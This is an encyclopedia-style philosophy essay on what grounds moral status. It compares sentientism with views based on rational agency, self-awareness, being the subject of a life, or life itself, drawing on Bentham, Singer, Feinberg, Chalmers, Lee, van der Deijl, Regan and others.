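# Sentience and Other Properties as Grounds of Moral Status

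## What do moral status, sentience and a "morally relevant property" mean?

A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. Some authors call this moral standing or moral considerability. Nearly everyone grants it to adult humans and most people grant it to dogs, but philosophers disagree about what a being needs in order to have it. Sentientism is the family of views that all and only beings capable of experience have moral status; in some versions, the experiences must be able to feel good or bad. Opponents think other properties, such as rational agency, autonomy or life itself, can also give a being moral status.

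Philosophers have long disagreed about what grounds moral status. In 1789, the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham asked whether animals can suffer, rather than whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer followed him in *Animal Liberation* (1975), arguing that a being must have the capacity for suffering and enjoyment to have any interests. Immanuel Kant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, instead based the dignity of rational beings on autonomy, the capacity to set ends through practical reasoning, and thought that we may treat beings without it as mere means. Arguments about abortion, livestock farming, the treatment of people with severe cognitive impairments and the protection of ecosystems all draw on some view of moral status, and some philosophers now ask about the moral status of machines.

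### Mattering for one's own sake

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers introduces moral status by comparing a cup with a dog. There may be excellent reasons not to smash a cup. It may belong to someone, for example, or have been passed down from a grandmother. These reasons all concern people, so the cup has only instrumental value. But most people think there is a reason not to kick a dog even if its owner does not care about it and nobody would ever find out, because it would hurt the dog. A being has moral status if there are reasons like this one, which are for the being's own sake and hold whatever the consequences for others.

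So a being can be treated carefully and still lack moral status. Kant, for example, opposed cruelty to animals for humans' sake rather than the animals', because he feared that people who practise it would go on to mistreat humans.

The strength of someone's reason to protect a being is also a poor guide to that being's moral status, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A parent has an extra reason not to kill her own child, but her child has no higher status than a neighbor's child. Someone who saves a human before a rabbit may think only that the human would lose more by dying, which is consistent with the two having equal status.

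Philosophers who allow degrees of moral status distinguish full from partial status. A being has full moral status if it matters as much as an ordinary adult human and in the same way, and partial moral status if it matters for its own sake but to a lesser extent. Full status is usually thought to bring a very strong presumption against killing the being or experimenting on it, strong enough that we may not kill it to save several others like it. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid it and to treat it fairly. They often call beings with full status "persons", whatever their species. Partial status could involve weaker reasons of the same kinds, or fewer kinds of reason. For example, there might be a presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing it. Not everyone accepts the distinction. Kant recognised only one level of status, and utilitarians tend to think that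 a being has moral status if its interests count in calculating what would be best.

If moral status comes in degrees, we can ask whether it keeps rising as a being has more of whatever matters. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, reads Warren as holding that status rises in proportion to the relevant property up to a threshold and then stays level, so a more intelligent adult has no stronger right to life than a less intelligent one. Warren defended the threshold partly by arguing that few of us could hope to live well without the protections it brings. Lovering replies that, on Warren's own understanding of moral status, benefits to other people cannot be what gives a being that status. He seems right, but his reply defeats only one argument for the threshold. The alternative, a scalar view on which status has no ceiling, has the unwelcome result that ordinary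 adults are not moral equals.

Sentience also comes in degrees, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out, so sentientists too have to say how much of it is enough for moral status and why.

### The ambiguity of "sentience"

In this debate, consciousness means subjective experience of any kind. A being is conscious when there is something it is like to be that being. Seeing red, feeling a toothache, working through a proof and deciding to stand up are all conscious experiences. Some experiences are pleasant or unpleasant, and others are, or at least seem, neutral.

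Chalmers finds three uses of "sentience". Some writers use it to mean consciousness in general, others to mean only the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad (he calls these affective experiences), and others to mean mere responsiveness to stimuli, which might involve no experience at all. In the third sense, even a thermostat might count as sentient, which is not what moral philosophers usually mean. The second sense is the most useful one to adopt, because the word "consciousness" already covers the first.

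The word "sentientism" has the same problem. Chalmers credits it to Richard Ryder, the psychologist and animal rights advocate. But according to the website Sentientism, John Rodman used it in 1977 to criticize Singer and Ryder, and Ryder was one of the first to use it approvingly. In *Souls and Sentientism*, Ryder (1991) refers to species that are "conscious or sentient" as if the two words were interchangeable, and says he could equally have named his view after consciousness if the resulting word were not so ugly. He also calls pain and pleasure "the two great poles of consciousness". A reader could conclude either that any experience is enough for moral status or that only pain and pleasure count. His letter to *The Spectator* from the same year doesn't settle the question. In it, Ryder (1991) wants respect to be "less for life than for sentiency", and expects the principle to cover sentient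 aliens and sentient machines when they appear.

Chalmers therefore splits the view in two:

- **Consciousness sentientism:** a being has moral status if and only if it has the capacity for consciousness. Bernstein (1998), in *On moral considerability*, defends a view of this type under the name "experientialism".
- **Affective sentientism:** a being has moral status if and only if it has the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Bentham and Singer belong here. Other authors call versions of it "hedonic" or "valence" sentientism.

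The distinction between being conscious and having good or bad feelings makes little practical difference for animals. Chalmers thinks that affect is among the most evolutionarily primitive kinds of consciousness, so an animal that experiences anything very probably experiences pain. Philosophers use imagined cases to separate the two. A philosophical Vulcan, named after the *Star Trek* species but more extreme, is conscious, thinks and pursues goals but never feels anything good or bad. A philosophical zombie behaves and functions as much like a human as possible but has no experience.

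### Necessary, sufficient, grounding

"Sentience is the basis of moral status" can mean at least three things, and people often slide between them.

If sentience is *necessary* for moral status, nothing without sentience has moral status. If it is *sufficient*, everything with sentience has moral status, and perhaps some other things do too. If sentience *grounds* moral status, a sentient being has moral status because it is sentient.

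Neither of the first two claims entails the other. Chalmers is equally confident that the capacity for good or bad feeling is sufficient for moral status and that it is not necessary. He is inclined, with much less confidence, to say that consciousness in general is both sufficient and necessary. Someone who argues that a dog matters because it can suffer has supported the claim that the capacity to suffer is sufficient, but has not shown that a tree doesn't matter if it can't suffer.

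A property can be necessary for moral status without being its ground, the property that directly gives a being that status. A person must be alive to hold a driving licence, but being alive is not what qualifies them for one. Sentience could likewise be something a being must have before its other properties can count. Even a condition that is both necessary and sufficient may not be the ground. Chalmers suggests, as a start towards an explanation, that a being has moral status because it is a welfare subject, meaning that things can go better or worse for it, and that only conscious beings are welfare subjects. If that is right, all and only conscious beings have moral status, but their status comes directly from being welfare subjects.

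If sentience is only the condition for having any moral status, other properties can determine how much status a being has. Chalmers finds "at least somewhat attractive" the view that consciousness of any kind grounds partial status and conscious thought grounds full status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bonnie Steinbock holds that a being has rights at full strength only if it is conscious and is someone's child. Her second condition is a relationship rather than an intellectual capacity.

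### The logical forms, and six cases

Write M(x) for "x has moral status", F(x) for "x has full moral status", and S(x), R(x) and L(x) for "x is sentient", "x is a rational agent" and "x is alive". The sign ↔ means "if and only if", → means "only if", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or" in the sense that allows both. The main positions then have these shapes:

- **Sentience alone:** M(x) ↔ S(x). No other property bears on whether a being has moral status.
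- **Sentience as entry condition:** M(x) → S(x), with other properties settling the rest. In a lenient version all sentient beings have some status and the rational ones have full status: M(x) ↔ S(x), and F(x) ↔ S(x) ∧ R(x). In a strict version sentience without the second property gives no status at all: M(x) ↔ S(x) ∧ R(x).
- **Any one of several:** M(x) ↔ S(x) ∨ R(x) ∨ L(x). The list could be longer or shorter.

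The formula specifies only which beings have moral status. A grounding claim also gives the reason they have it, so two philosophers could accept the same formula and still disagree about why it holds.

The table applies the three forms to six cases, using the lenient version of the entry condition. "Sentient" here has its narrow meaning, capable of good or bad feeling. Rational agency means acting on reasons and not just on impulse. Newborns certainly lack it, and on most accounts dogs do too.

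| Case | Conscious | Good or bad feeling | Rational agency | Alive | Sentience alone | Sentience as entry, agency for full status | Any one of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Status | Full | Status |
| Newborn | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Status | Partial | Status |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Status | Partial | Status |
| Tree | No | No | No | Yes | None | None | Status |
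| Vulcan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None (status if any consciousness will do) | None (full if any consciousness will do) | Status |
| Zombie | No | No | Arguably | Yes, if a physical duplicate of a human | None | None | Status, if it is alive or a rational agent |

All five theories surveyed in 1000-Word Philosophy (2022) include adult humans, though for different reasons, so the adult human case doesn't help us choose between them. The tree tests whether being alive is enough for moral status. Affective sentientists and consciousness sentientists disagree about the Vulcan. They agree that the zombie lacks moral status, but anyone who thinks that agency or life can ground moral status without experience would disagree with both.

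The newborn and the dog have the same marks in all four property columns, so any rule based only on these properties must treat them alike. But most people believe that newborns have full moral status and that most animals do not. The entry-condition view in the table denies the newborn full status. A view on which sentience brings full status grants it to the dog, a result some defenders of animals welcome. Adding a fifth property, such as the potential to develop reason, would separate the newborn from the dog, but humans with severe and permanent cognitive impairments would still lack full status. Membership of a species whose members typically reason would include them, but moral status would then rest on facts about descent or DNA that seem to have no moral importance of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that no existing account fully vindicates the common belief. This counts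 against every form in the table, so it does little to favor either sentientists or their opponents.

### Which properties, and whether to look at properties at all

Lovering describes a "morally relevant property" as one that is necessary, sufficient or both for moral status. His candidates from the literature include consciousness, sentience, desires, memory, moral agency and membership of a social or biological community. By that standard, sentience is a morally relevant property like any other. A sentientist and a philosopher who thinks that only rationality counts disagree about which property moral status depends on, but their theories have the same structure.

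So there are two disputes. The first is about which properties ground moral status, and how many. Sentientists hold that only sentience does, while Warren (1997) argues that no single property can be the sole criterion and proposes seven principles instead. The second is about whether moral status is grounded in a being's own properties. Defenders of a relational approach say it arises instead in relations between beings.

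The line between the disputes is a little blurred. Warren's list draws on what she calls "both intrinsic and relational properties", a passage Warnock quotes approvingly in a review of the book, and belonging to a species is also a relation of sorts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* draws the line more narrowly, between accounts that base moral status on a being's individual attributes and accounts that reject that basis. Either way, sentientism falls on the properties side. An argument that Vulcans matter would therefore count against affective sentientism but not against the properties approach. A successful relational argument would count against sentientists and most of their usual opponents.

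## Why might a being have to experience something in order to matter?

The best-known argument for sentientism starts from interests. To treat a being well for its own sake, we have to do something that is good for it, and it is hard to see how anything could be good or bad for a thing that has no experiences. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A being has moral status only if it has interests.
2. A being has interests only if something can be good or bad for it.
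3. Something can be good or bad for a being only if that being can have experiences.
4. So a being has moral status only if it can have experiences.

One argument has three premises: a being matters morally only if it has interests, it has interests only if things can be good or bad for it, and things can be good or bad for it only if it can have experiences. Together they imply that a being matters morally only if it can have experiences. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. It concludes only that the capacity for experience is necessary for moral status. An argument that this capacity is sufficient would need the converse premises, such as that any being with interests matters morally.

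### Bentham, Singer and Feinberg on interests

Bentham's famous question about whether animals can suffer comes from a passage about the law, which had treated enslaved people much as it still treated animals. He hoped people would one day see that the number of a creature's legs or the hairiness of its skin is as poor a reason as skin colour for abandoning it to a tormentor. He argued that reason and speech could not mark the boundary either, because a grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a month-old infant. This argument supports including every being that can suffer, but it gives no reason to exclude other beings. Bentham still thought we may kill animals for food, because they do not dread the future as we do and are "never the worse for being dead".

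Singer added the exclusion in *Animal Liberation*, writing that if a being cannot suffer or enjoy anything, "there is nothing to be taken into account". In his version of the argument, the experiences in the third premise must feel good or bad.

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg (1974) defended the link between interests and moral claims in more detail, although his topic was rights, which are more specific than moral status. According to his "interest principle", the beings that can have rights are exactly those that have, or can have, interests. He gave two reasons. Someone must be able to represent a right holder, and nobody can represent a being that has no interests. A right holder must also itself be able to benefit, and nothing benefits a being that has no good of its own. The Taj Mahal would decay without care, and its custodians may have strict duties to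 maintain it, but they do so for the people who value it, because nothing they do can help or hurt the building itself.

Feinberg has more trouble excluding trees than buildings. He says that mere things have no interests because they have no "conative life", which for him includes unconscious drives and "direction of growth" as well as conscious wishes. Trees do have a direction of growth. To exclude them, he adds that interests come from desires and aims, which presuppose something like belief. An animal wants a thing because it seems to have some feature the animal is after, or because the animal expects it to lead to something else. A tree has no such beliefs, so on this account it has no interests.

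But this makes belief the condition for having interests, and having beliefs may not be the same as having experiences. Feinberg allows that a brute longing without beliefs might be a primitive form of consciousness, but he denies that it would count as a desire. So a being could have experiences and still fail his test, while a machine with beliefs and aims but no experience, if such a thing is possible, would pass it. His argument supports the third premise only if believing and wanting require experience.

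### Do plants have interests?

The argument from interests assumes that a being has moral status only if it has interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, observes that philosophers dispute this premise, though nearly everyone agrees that having interests is enough for moral status. A Kantian, for example, could say that we owe a rational agent respect for its choices whether or not the respect does it any good.

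The premise that a being has interests only if things can be good or bad for it is close to a definition, provided "interest" keeps one meaning throughout the argument. Taking an interest in something requires a mind, but something can be in a being's interest whether or not the being cares about it. Water seems to be in a plant's interest, though no plant takes an interest in water. So plants could still have moral status even if moral status requires that things can be in a being's interest and only beings with minds can take an interest in things.

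Feinberg thinks that talk of what plants need misleads us. Saying that something needs a thing may mean that it cannot perform some function without it, or that it is harmed without it. A car needs petrol only in the first sense, and he thinks the same is true of a tree's need for sunlight. He argues that even talk of plants flourishing usually reflects our own interests. A gardener who pinches off dead flowers before they seed frustrates the bush's own tendency to produce seeds, yet we say that the bush flourishes because it keeps producing the blooms we like. He concedes that people also speak of weeds flourishing, but attributes this to irony or metaphor. That explanation seems inadequate, because a botanist who reports that a weed is thriving probably means it literally.

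Moore, in *Is Animal Liberation Speciesist?*, argues that Singer is being as arbitrary as the speciesists he attacks when he says that only sentient beings have interests. Moore defends Aristotle's view that it is good for every living thing to fulfil its natural function, using an argument modelled on Singer's. Singer reasons that pain is bad for us, that other animals are similar enough to us to feel pain, and that pain is therefore bad for them. Moore reasons that nourishment and bodily integrity are good for us apart from any pleasure they bring, that plants, fungi and bacteria have the same needs, and that meeting those needs is therefore good for them too.

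In the comments under Moore's essay, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that rain is "bad for" a laptop in much the same way, and nobody infers that laptops have interests. As a test, he suggested that we can imagine ourselves in the place of any genuine welfare subject, such as a pig in a factory farm, but a mushroom has no perspective to imagine. Moore answered that damage to a laptop is bad only relative to what its users want, whereas rain can be good for a plant even if it is good for nothing else. He also objected that a creature's welfare cannot depend on what another creature can imagine. He added that if Thomas Nagel is right that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat, the test would exclude pigs as well.

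Moore is right that a plant differs from a laptop in this respect, but his claim about humans is the weak point in his argument. Food keeps a person alive, and being alive lets her have everything else that she values. If she had permanently lost consciousness, many people would doubt that nourishing her body still did *her* any good. Moore also says that he uses "benefit" and "harm" in a sense that carries no moral weight. He can know that sunlight is good for a houseplant without knowing whether he ought to move it. Sentientists can accept that plants have interests in that sense and restate the third premise to say that nothing can be good or bad for a being *in a way that gives us moral reasons* unless the being can have experiences. Plants are not a counterexample to the restated premise, but it is much closer to the conclusion, so sentientists would need to argue for it separately.

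### The argument from welfare

Many philosophers now put the argument in terms of welfare, which shortens it:

1. Only welfare subjects have moral status.
2. Only conscious beings are welfare subjects.
3. So only conscious beings have moral status.

Chalmers's tentative explanation of moral status rests on these premises. He admits that his intuitions about who has moral status are often clearer than his intuitions about who has welfare, and that he uses them as a guide to who has welfare. This is harmless when explaining moral status, but someone who decides that zombies have no welfare because they don't seem to matter cannot then cite their lack of welfare as proof that they don't matter.

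Whether only conscious beings are welfare subjects depends partly on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory. According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse. According to desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes better when the being gets what it wants. According to objective-list theories, basic goods such as knowledge and friendship improve a life whether or not the being wants or enjoys them.

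If hedonism is true, a being without experiences has nothing good or bad in its life, so only conscious beings are welfare subjects. But hedonism also implies that conscious beings who cannot feel good or bad, such as Vulcans, are not welfare subjects, and some sentientists do not want to exclude them. Chalmers also thinks that hedonism is false, for the reasons Robert Nozick gave in his thought experiment about a machine that could supply any experiences we liked. Two people can have the same experiences while only one of them is deceived, and the deceived one seems to be worse off. Feinberg similarly thinks that a libel spread about him in a remote part of the country would injure him even if he never found out, because he has an interest in his reputation as well as in not feeling hurt.

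These examples count against the claim that only experiences affect welfare, but not against the claim that only beings with experiences have welfare, since the victims of the deception and the libel are both conscious. Without hedonism, however, it is much less obvious why welfare should require consciousness. There seem to be unconscious desires and unconscious knowledge, and if satisfying a desire is good for a conscious being, it is unclear why it wouldn't also be good for a being that has desires but no experience. Van der Deijl (2025) discusses this difficulty as the "Problem of Positive Goods" in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*. A computer seems to possess knowledge, and a robot may beat the best human Go player, which looks like an achievement. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make a similar case about desire-satisfaction and objective-list theories, and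 Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, grants that both kinds of theory appear to apply to non-conscious systems.

One response is to deny that non-conscious beings can have the goods in question. Philosophers have argued separately that desire, knowledge and friendship each require consciousness. Chalmers points out that this response depends on contestable views in the philosophy of mind. Another response is to make experience part of every good, so that a satisfied desire, for example, improves a life only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. That is hard to reconcile with Feinberg's example of a libel that harms him without his ever being aware of it.

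Chalmers prefers a third way, which he calls speculative. He suggests that consciousness *enables* other goods to have value, so it need not be part of every good. Things are genuinely meaningful, and therefore genuinely valuable, only to a conscious being. He adds, as an option, that consciousness acquaints a being with at least some objects or properties, and that without such acquaintance nothing would be anything to it. Satisfying a desire can then be worth more to someone than any experience it brings, even though it would be worth nothing to a being with no experience. He allows that forests and zombies might have a lesser kind of welfare, one that "is not anything to a being".

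Lee uses an analogy to show that this structure is at least coherent. An object's weight depends on its mass, but if no gravitational force acts on the object, it has mass and no weight. Likewise, a being's welfare could depend on how many of its desires it satisfies, even if only conscious beings have any welfare. On a permissive theory of desire, even a thermostat has desires. A philosopher could accept that theory and hold that satisfied desires are the only welfare good, yet consistently deny that the thermostat benefits when the room warms up.

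Lee goes beyond consistency and offers some positive evidence that welfare requires consciousness. We use the idea of welfare to ask whether someone has a life worth living or is better off than someone else, and these questions sound odd when we ask them about non-conscious things. For example, it is odd to wonder whether you are doing better than McDonald's. People also tend to think that a person stops being a welfare subject when she dies, and philosophers often define death as the permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness. The evidence about plants is more mixed, because it is normal to ask whether a houseplant is doing well, though odd to ask whether it has a life worth living.

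Bradford (2023), in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, is not persuaded that welfare requires consciousness. She says many philosophers tacitly accept that it does, and that insisting on this without a compelling rationale is objectionably "consciousist". Chalmers's proposal is meant to provide such a rationale. Its weakness is the step from "nothing is meaningful *to* a non-conscious being", which is very plausible, to "nothing is good *for* it", which defenders of plants or machines deny. Calling consciousness the thing that enables value doesn't yet give them a reason to change their minds.

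### Zombies on the tracks

Chalmers also tests the conclusion directly, without relying on a theory of welfare. A runaway trolley will hit one of two tracks, and you have to choose which. On one track is a conscious being, and on the other are one or more philosophical zombies. You are to ignore anything the zombies might do for others. He varies who is on each track:

| Who is on the tracks | What saving the conscious being would suggest | Chalmers's own judgement |
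|---|---|---|
| One human, one zombie | Consciousness counts for something | A strong judgement that we should save the human |
| One human, five zombies | Zombies lack full moral status | A reasonably strong but weaker judgement that we should save the human |
| One chicken, a planet of humanoid zombies | Zombies have no moral status | Quite unclear |

The case with one human and one zombie proves the least. As with the human and the rabbit, someone may save the human only because the human has more to lose. The case with five zombies is a harder test, because five beings with full moral status would normally outweigh one. But sentientists deny that zombies have even partial moral status, and only the chicken case tests that denial. People's intuitions about that case divide widely, and Chalmers himself is no longer confident.

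Chalmers says he would kill the chicken if he had to choose between it and a planet of zombies. One reason is moral uncertainty. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that each zombie matters as much as a chicken. A thousand zombies are then worth one chicken in expectation, and a planet of eight billion is worth eight million chickens. Somebody who is 99.9 percent sure that zombies don't matter should therefore still save the planet, so Chalmers's choice is not evidence that they do matter. His second explanation is that zombies may have intelligence, rationality or agency, which could give them some moral status without experience. He concludes that intuition strongly supports the view that consciousness matters a great deal, but gives somewhat weaker support to the view that moral status requires it. The philosopher Neil Levy objects that arguments of this kind beg the question.

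### Is sentientism a prejudice like speciesism?

Singer's case against speciesism seems to create a problem for his own view. He holds that equal interests matter equally, whoever has them. Two interests are equal if they make the same difference to the welfare of the beings that have them. If a human and an octopus suffer equally bad pains, a speciesist thinks the human's pain matters more because a human is feeling it, much as a racist gives extra weight to the interests of his own race. Shelly Kagan objected that Singer counts only the interests of sentient beings, and so speciesism is "no more a mere prejudice than sentientism".

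Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, replies that the two views differ in an important way:

- Some non-humans clearly have interests.
- No non-conscious entities clearly have interests.

Almost everyone agrees that an octopus can be better or worse off and that pain is bad for it. There is no similar agreement about any plant, corporation or machine. Speciesists are therefore open to the charge of unequal treatment, because they typically admit that the octopus has an interest in avoiding pain and then discount it. Sentientists can answer the same charge by denying that plants, corporations and machines have any interests to discount.

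Lee makes the point more precise by writing out the version of sentientism that would exactly parallel speciesism. Let X be the set of interests of conscious beings and Z the set of interests of non-conscious ones. Let w(x) be the difference an interest x makes to welfare, and m(x) how much it matters morally. The parallel view is that, for every x in X and every z in Z, if w(x) = w(z), then m(x) > m(z). If non-conscious beings have no interests, Z is empty and the formula is trivially true, but so is the opposing formula, which ends in m(x) = m(z). A definition on which sentientism and its denial could both be true is a bad one, so Lee concludes that sentientism is instead a view about which beings have interests.

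He therefore defines sentientism as the view that consciousness is what *makes* an entity a welfare subject. He thinks it is not enough for consciousness to be a necessary condition, because a property can be necessary for having interests without mattering morally. For example, quarks and other fundamental particles have no interests, but nobody thinks that being non-fundamental matters morally.

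Lee uses "clearly", roughly, for claims that are near-universally accepted and widely supported in the literature. That standard is enough to answer Kagan's charge that Singer contradicts himself by rejecting speciesism while accepting sentientism. Kagan's parallel works only if some non-conscious beings have interests that the sentientist ignores, and this premise is far more controversial than the premise that some animals have interests.

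But widespread agreement on a boundary doesn't make it the right one. Suppose most philosophers believed, as some followers of Descartes did, that animals feel nothing. Then it would not be clear, in Lee's sense, that any non-human has interests, and the view that only humans have interests would be as secure as sentientism is now. That view would still be false, and disastrous for animals. Lee acknowledges that he is comparing burdens of proof and has not shown that sentientism is true. A better reply to the charge of prejudice would rely on the reasons behind the agreement. We can explain why pain is bad for the octopus. A critic of sentientism has to name something that is bad for a non-conscious being in a way that should concern us, and the example of plants shows how hard it is to find one that isn't disputed.

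### Van der Deijl's welfare-level view

Philosophers who agree that all and only conscious beings have moral status can still disagree about why. Van der Deijl, who uses "sentience" to mean consciousness of any kind, rejects two common explanations and proposes a third.

One explanation is that consciousness gives a being moral status because it is valuable to that being. Van der Deijl challenges this with the imagined case of Constanze, who has a medical condition that makes her consciousness worth exactly nothing to her. She feels no pleasure, and if consciousness is itself worth something to her, constant unpleasantness cancels that out. Yet we would wrong her by withholding a treatment that could restore her to normal life. Van der Deijl argues that this isn't because her life contained good things before she fell ill, since she would matter just as much if she had been born with the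 condition. He also imagines Peaks, whose wonderful and horrendous experiences balance out.

These cases count against the idea that moral status depends on the *balance* of value in a being's experiences. They are weaker evidence against the view that consciousness is always one good among others. On that view, Constanze has something good in her life, even from birth, but something bad offsets it, and Peaks has plenty of both good and bad.

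The other explanation is that moral status depends on the capacity for welfare, which consciousness gives a being. Van der Deijl objects that capacities can be more or less remote. A tree can grow leaves now, a sapling will be able to later, and an acorn's capacity is more remote still. If moral status requires an immediate capacity to have good or bad experiences, Constanze has no moral status. If a remote capacity is enough, a frozen human embryo has moral status, and so does a computer system that engineers might one day make conscious. A sentientist cannot accept this, because neither is conscious now.

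One could compromise by counting only capacities that depend on a being's internal make-up. Constanze's brain may still contain the parts that produce good and bad feelings, while a computer has no such parts. Van der Deijl responds with the case of El, who has to stay awake during surgery. A drug could switch off the brain centres that make her experiences pleasant or unpleasant, or surgeons could remove those centres during the operation and then put them back exactly as they were. El's experience would be the same either way. But if moral status depended on internal capacities, she would keep it under the drug and lose it when the centres were removed, which is very hard to believe.

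van der Deijl proposes instead that consciousness gives a being a *level* of welfare. Once there is something it is like to be you, it is good, bad or neutral to be you, and neutral is a level too. His revised argument keeps the premise that a being with moral status has interests that matter morally. It adds that a being has such interests if and only if it has a level of welfare, and that all and only conscious beings have one. Lee, who defends a similar view, compares welfare with electric charge. A photon always has a charge of zero, and this is different from having no charge value at all, as is presumably true of the number seven.

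To show that the difference matters morally, van der Deijl asks us to choose between two beings. We can install a module in a non-conscious robot that will make it conscious and give it a mostly pleasant life, or we can give the same sort of life to a "Neutral", a being that is already conscious but has nothing good or bad in its experience. He thinks choosing the robot would be unfair to the Neutral, because the Neutral is already someone we can pass over, while the robot has no "sake" for us to act for.

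Many readers will share this judgement, although anyone who doubts that neutral experience gives a being interests may not. The claim that *only* conscious beings have a level of welfare is easier to dispute. Van der Deijl supports it by asking how good it is to *be* the robot, and answering that there is nothing it is like to be the robot. If a being's welfare is how good it is to be that being, then welfare seems to require a point of view. But a desire-satisfaction theorist who thinks robots can have desires would measure the robot's welfare by how many of its desires are satisfied, and would say the robot has a level of welfare even without consciousness.

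The problem about capacities also returns. A person in dreamless sleep has no experiences, so if a level of welfare requires present experience, she has no moral status until she wakes. If the capacity for experience is enough, van der Deijl has to say how remote the capacity may be, which again raises the question of whether the embryo and the computer qualify. He could reply that the sleeper's brain still contains everything that consciousness requires. But we can adapt El's case so that one anaesthetic makes her unconscious by suppressing the relevant parts of her brain and another by briefly removing them. It seems no easier to believe that she would lose her moral status only with the second. Lee calls the version that requires a present conscious state "quite radical" and defends the capacity version, but he leaves the analysis of capacities to metaphysicians.

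## What would a list of morally relevant properties contain, and how would it work?

Arguments that a being has moral status tend to take the same form: anything with property P has moral status, this being has P, and so this being has moral status. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates this form with Peter Singer and Tom Regan. Defenders of a list view allow several properties to serve as P, so they have to decide which ones to include and how to assess a being that has only some of them. The usual candidates are rational agency, self-awareness, being the subject of a life, being alive and belonging to a community. Some critics suspect that philosophers compile these lists by starting from human traits.

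### Rational agency

Kant based dignity on autonomy, and later Kantians have tried to explain why a capacity for setting ends should matter so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Christine Korsgaard's influential attempt. For example, someone who decides to learn the violin treats learning it as worthwhile. Korsgaard argues that it is worthwhile because a being who can choose for reasons has chosen it. So anyone who makes a choice presupposes that their own capacity to choose is valuable, and consistency requires them to value the same capacity in everyone who has it.

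Both steps are open to doubt. A person might be unable to avoid treating her capacity as valuable even if it is not, just as a gambler may be unable to stop feeling that her luck is about to change. The person might also value the capacity only because it is hers.

Contractualists think moral rules are the ones rational agents would agree to live by, so anyone who can make and keep such an agreement gets full protection. This explains well why agents have full moral status, but it is harder to apply to infants and animals, who cannot bargain. Some of the theories that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* calls "direct but unequal" similarly give animals a lesser status because they cannot respect others' rights in return.

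Newborns are the familiar hard case for basing moral status on rational agency, and Richard Arneson raises another. He imagines a being that sets only a few ends in its whole life, each time choosing between two or three simple options. Because it can set ends, a Kantian should count it as the equal of any other agent. But if this capacity is so valuable, it is hard to see why having vastly more of it should make no difference to moral status.

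Which beings qualify also depends on how demanding the definition of "agency" is. *The Agency Account of Moral Status* (Wilcox 2017) defines it as the capacity to act on motivating reasons, and argues that sentient animals have it and are therefore our moral equals. So a philosopher could make agency the only item on the list and still reach conclusions close to Singer's. Whether agency could count in a being without any experience is a separate dispute.

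### Self-awareness over time

In his 1972 article *Abortion and Infanticide*, Michael Tooley argued that a right to something protects a desire for it, so a being can have the right only if it can have the desire. To want to go on existing, a being needs some idea of itself as a continuing subject of experiences. Tooley concluded that only beings with that idea have a right to life, and accepted that newborn infants don't have one. He also had to amend the principle to cover people who are asleep and people who have been conditioned not to want to live.

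Singer uses "person" for rational and self-aware beings, which is narrower than its usual meaning in this debate. Killing a self-aware being frustrates its plans for the future, which a being without any idea of its future doesn't have. But Singer thinks that equal interests count equally, so on his view self-awareness affects which interests a being has but not how much each interest counts.

Jeff McMahan takes the importance of time further in *Suffering and Moral Status*. He imagines an individual that feels pleasure and pain but has no psychological connections between one moment and the next. McMahan thinks nothing important would change if an exact copy replaced it and went on to have the same experiences. The individual would matter only as the physical basis of good and bad states. This challenges the claim that sentience is sufficient for moral status, since the individual is sentient.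 A sentientist could reply that the case shows only that such a being loses nothing by dying. We would still have a reason to relieve its pain, and it is hard to see for whose sake we would do so if not its own.

### Being the subject of a life

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Regan wanted a property that would explain why we may not use a being merely as a resource. He proposed being the subject of a life, which requires more than sentience but less than rational agency. A subject of a life has beliefs, desires, memories, emotions and some sense of its future, and its life can go well or badly for it regardless of how useful it is to others.

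Regan says that utilitarians treat individuals like cups, valuing only the liquid inside. He thinks that individuals themselves have value too, which he calls "inherent value". He argues that we may not use infants or people with severe cognitive impairments for others' benefit, even though they are not moral agents. The property they share with moral agents is being subjects of a life, and many animals have it too. Regan concludes that all subjects of a life have equal inherent value. He would still throw a dog out of an overfull lifeboat before a human, because he thinks the dog would lose less by dying.

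Warren (1987), in *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory*, finds Regan's case for animal rights unpersuasive and its consequences unacceptable to a reasonable person. She thinks inherent value is obscure and doubts that anyone can sharply distinguish subjects of a life from other beings. Regan is most confident that normal mammals over a year old are subjects of a life. That leaves doubt about birds, fish, and newborn humans, who probably have little sense of their future. Warren would extend rights to all sentient animals, but she thinks most animals' rights are weaker than ours.

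### Being alive, and belonging to a community

In *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), Kenneth Goodpaster argued that the capacity to feel pleasure and pain evolved because it helps organisms stay alive. He thought it would be odd if this capacity gave a being moral status but being alive did not. But we can't infer how much a capacity matters from why it evolved. Love may have evolved because it helps parents raise their young, and few people conclude that love matters less than reproduction.

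Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986) relies instead on the idea that every organism has a good of its own. A tree grows, repairs itself and reproduces, and we can help or hinder it. Some philosophers use natural selection to explain what is good for a tree without mentioning anybody's wishes. On their account, a part or trait works well if it does what past selection favoured it for doing, as a cactus's spines do when they keep animals from eating it. Perry (2023), in *Dignity Beyond the Human*, thinks this is the most plausible account available, though it has an awkward result. If a Venus flytrap suddenly grew a stem that shot out to catch flies, the stem would surely help the plant, but the account couldn't count it as good for the plant because no earlier flytrap had one.

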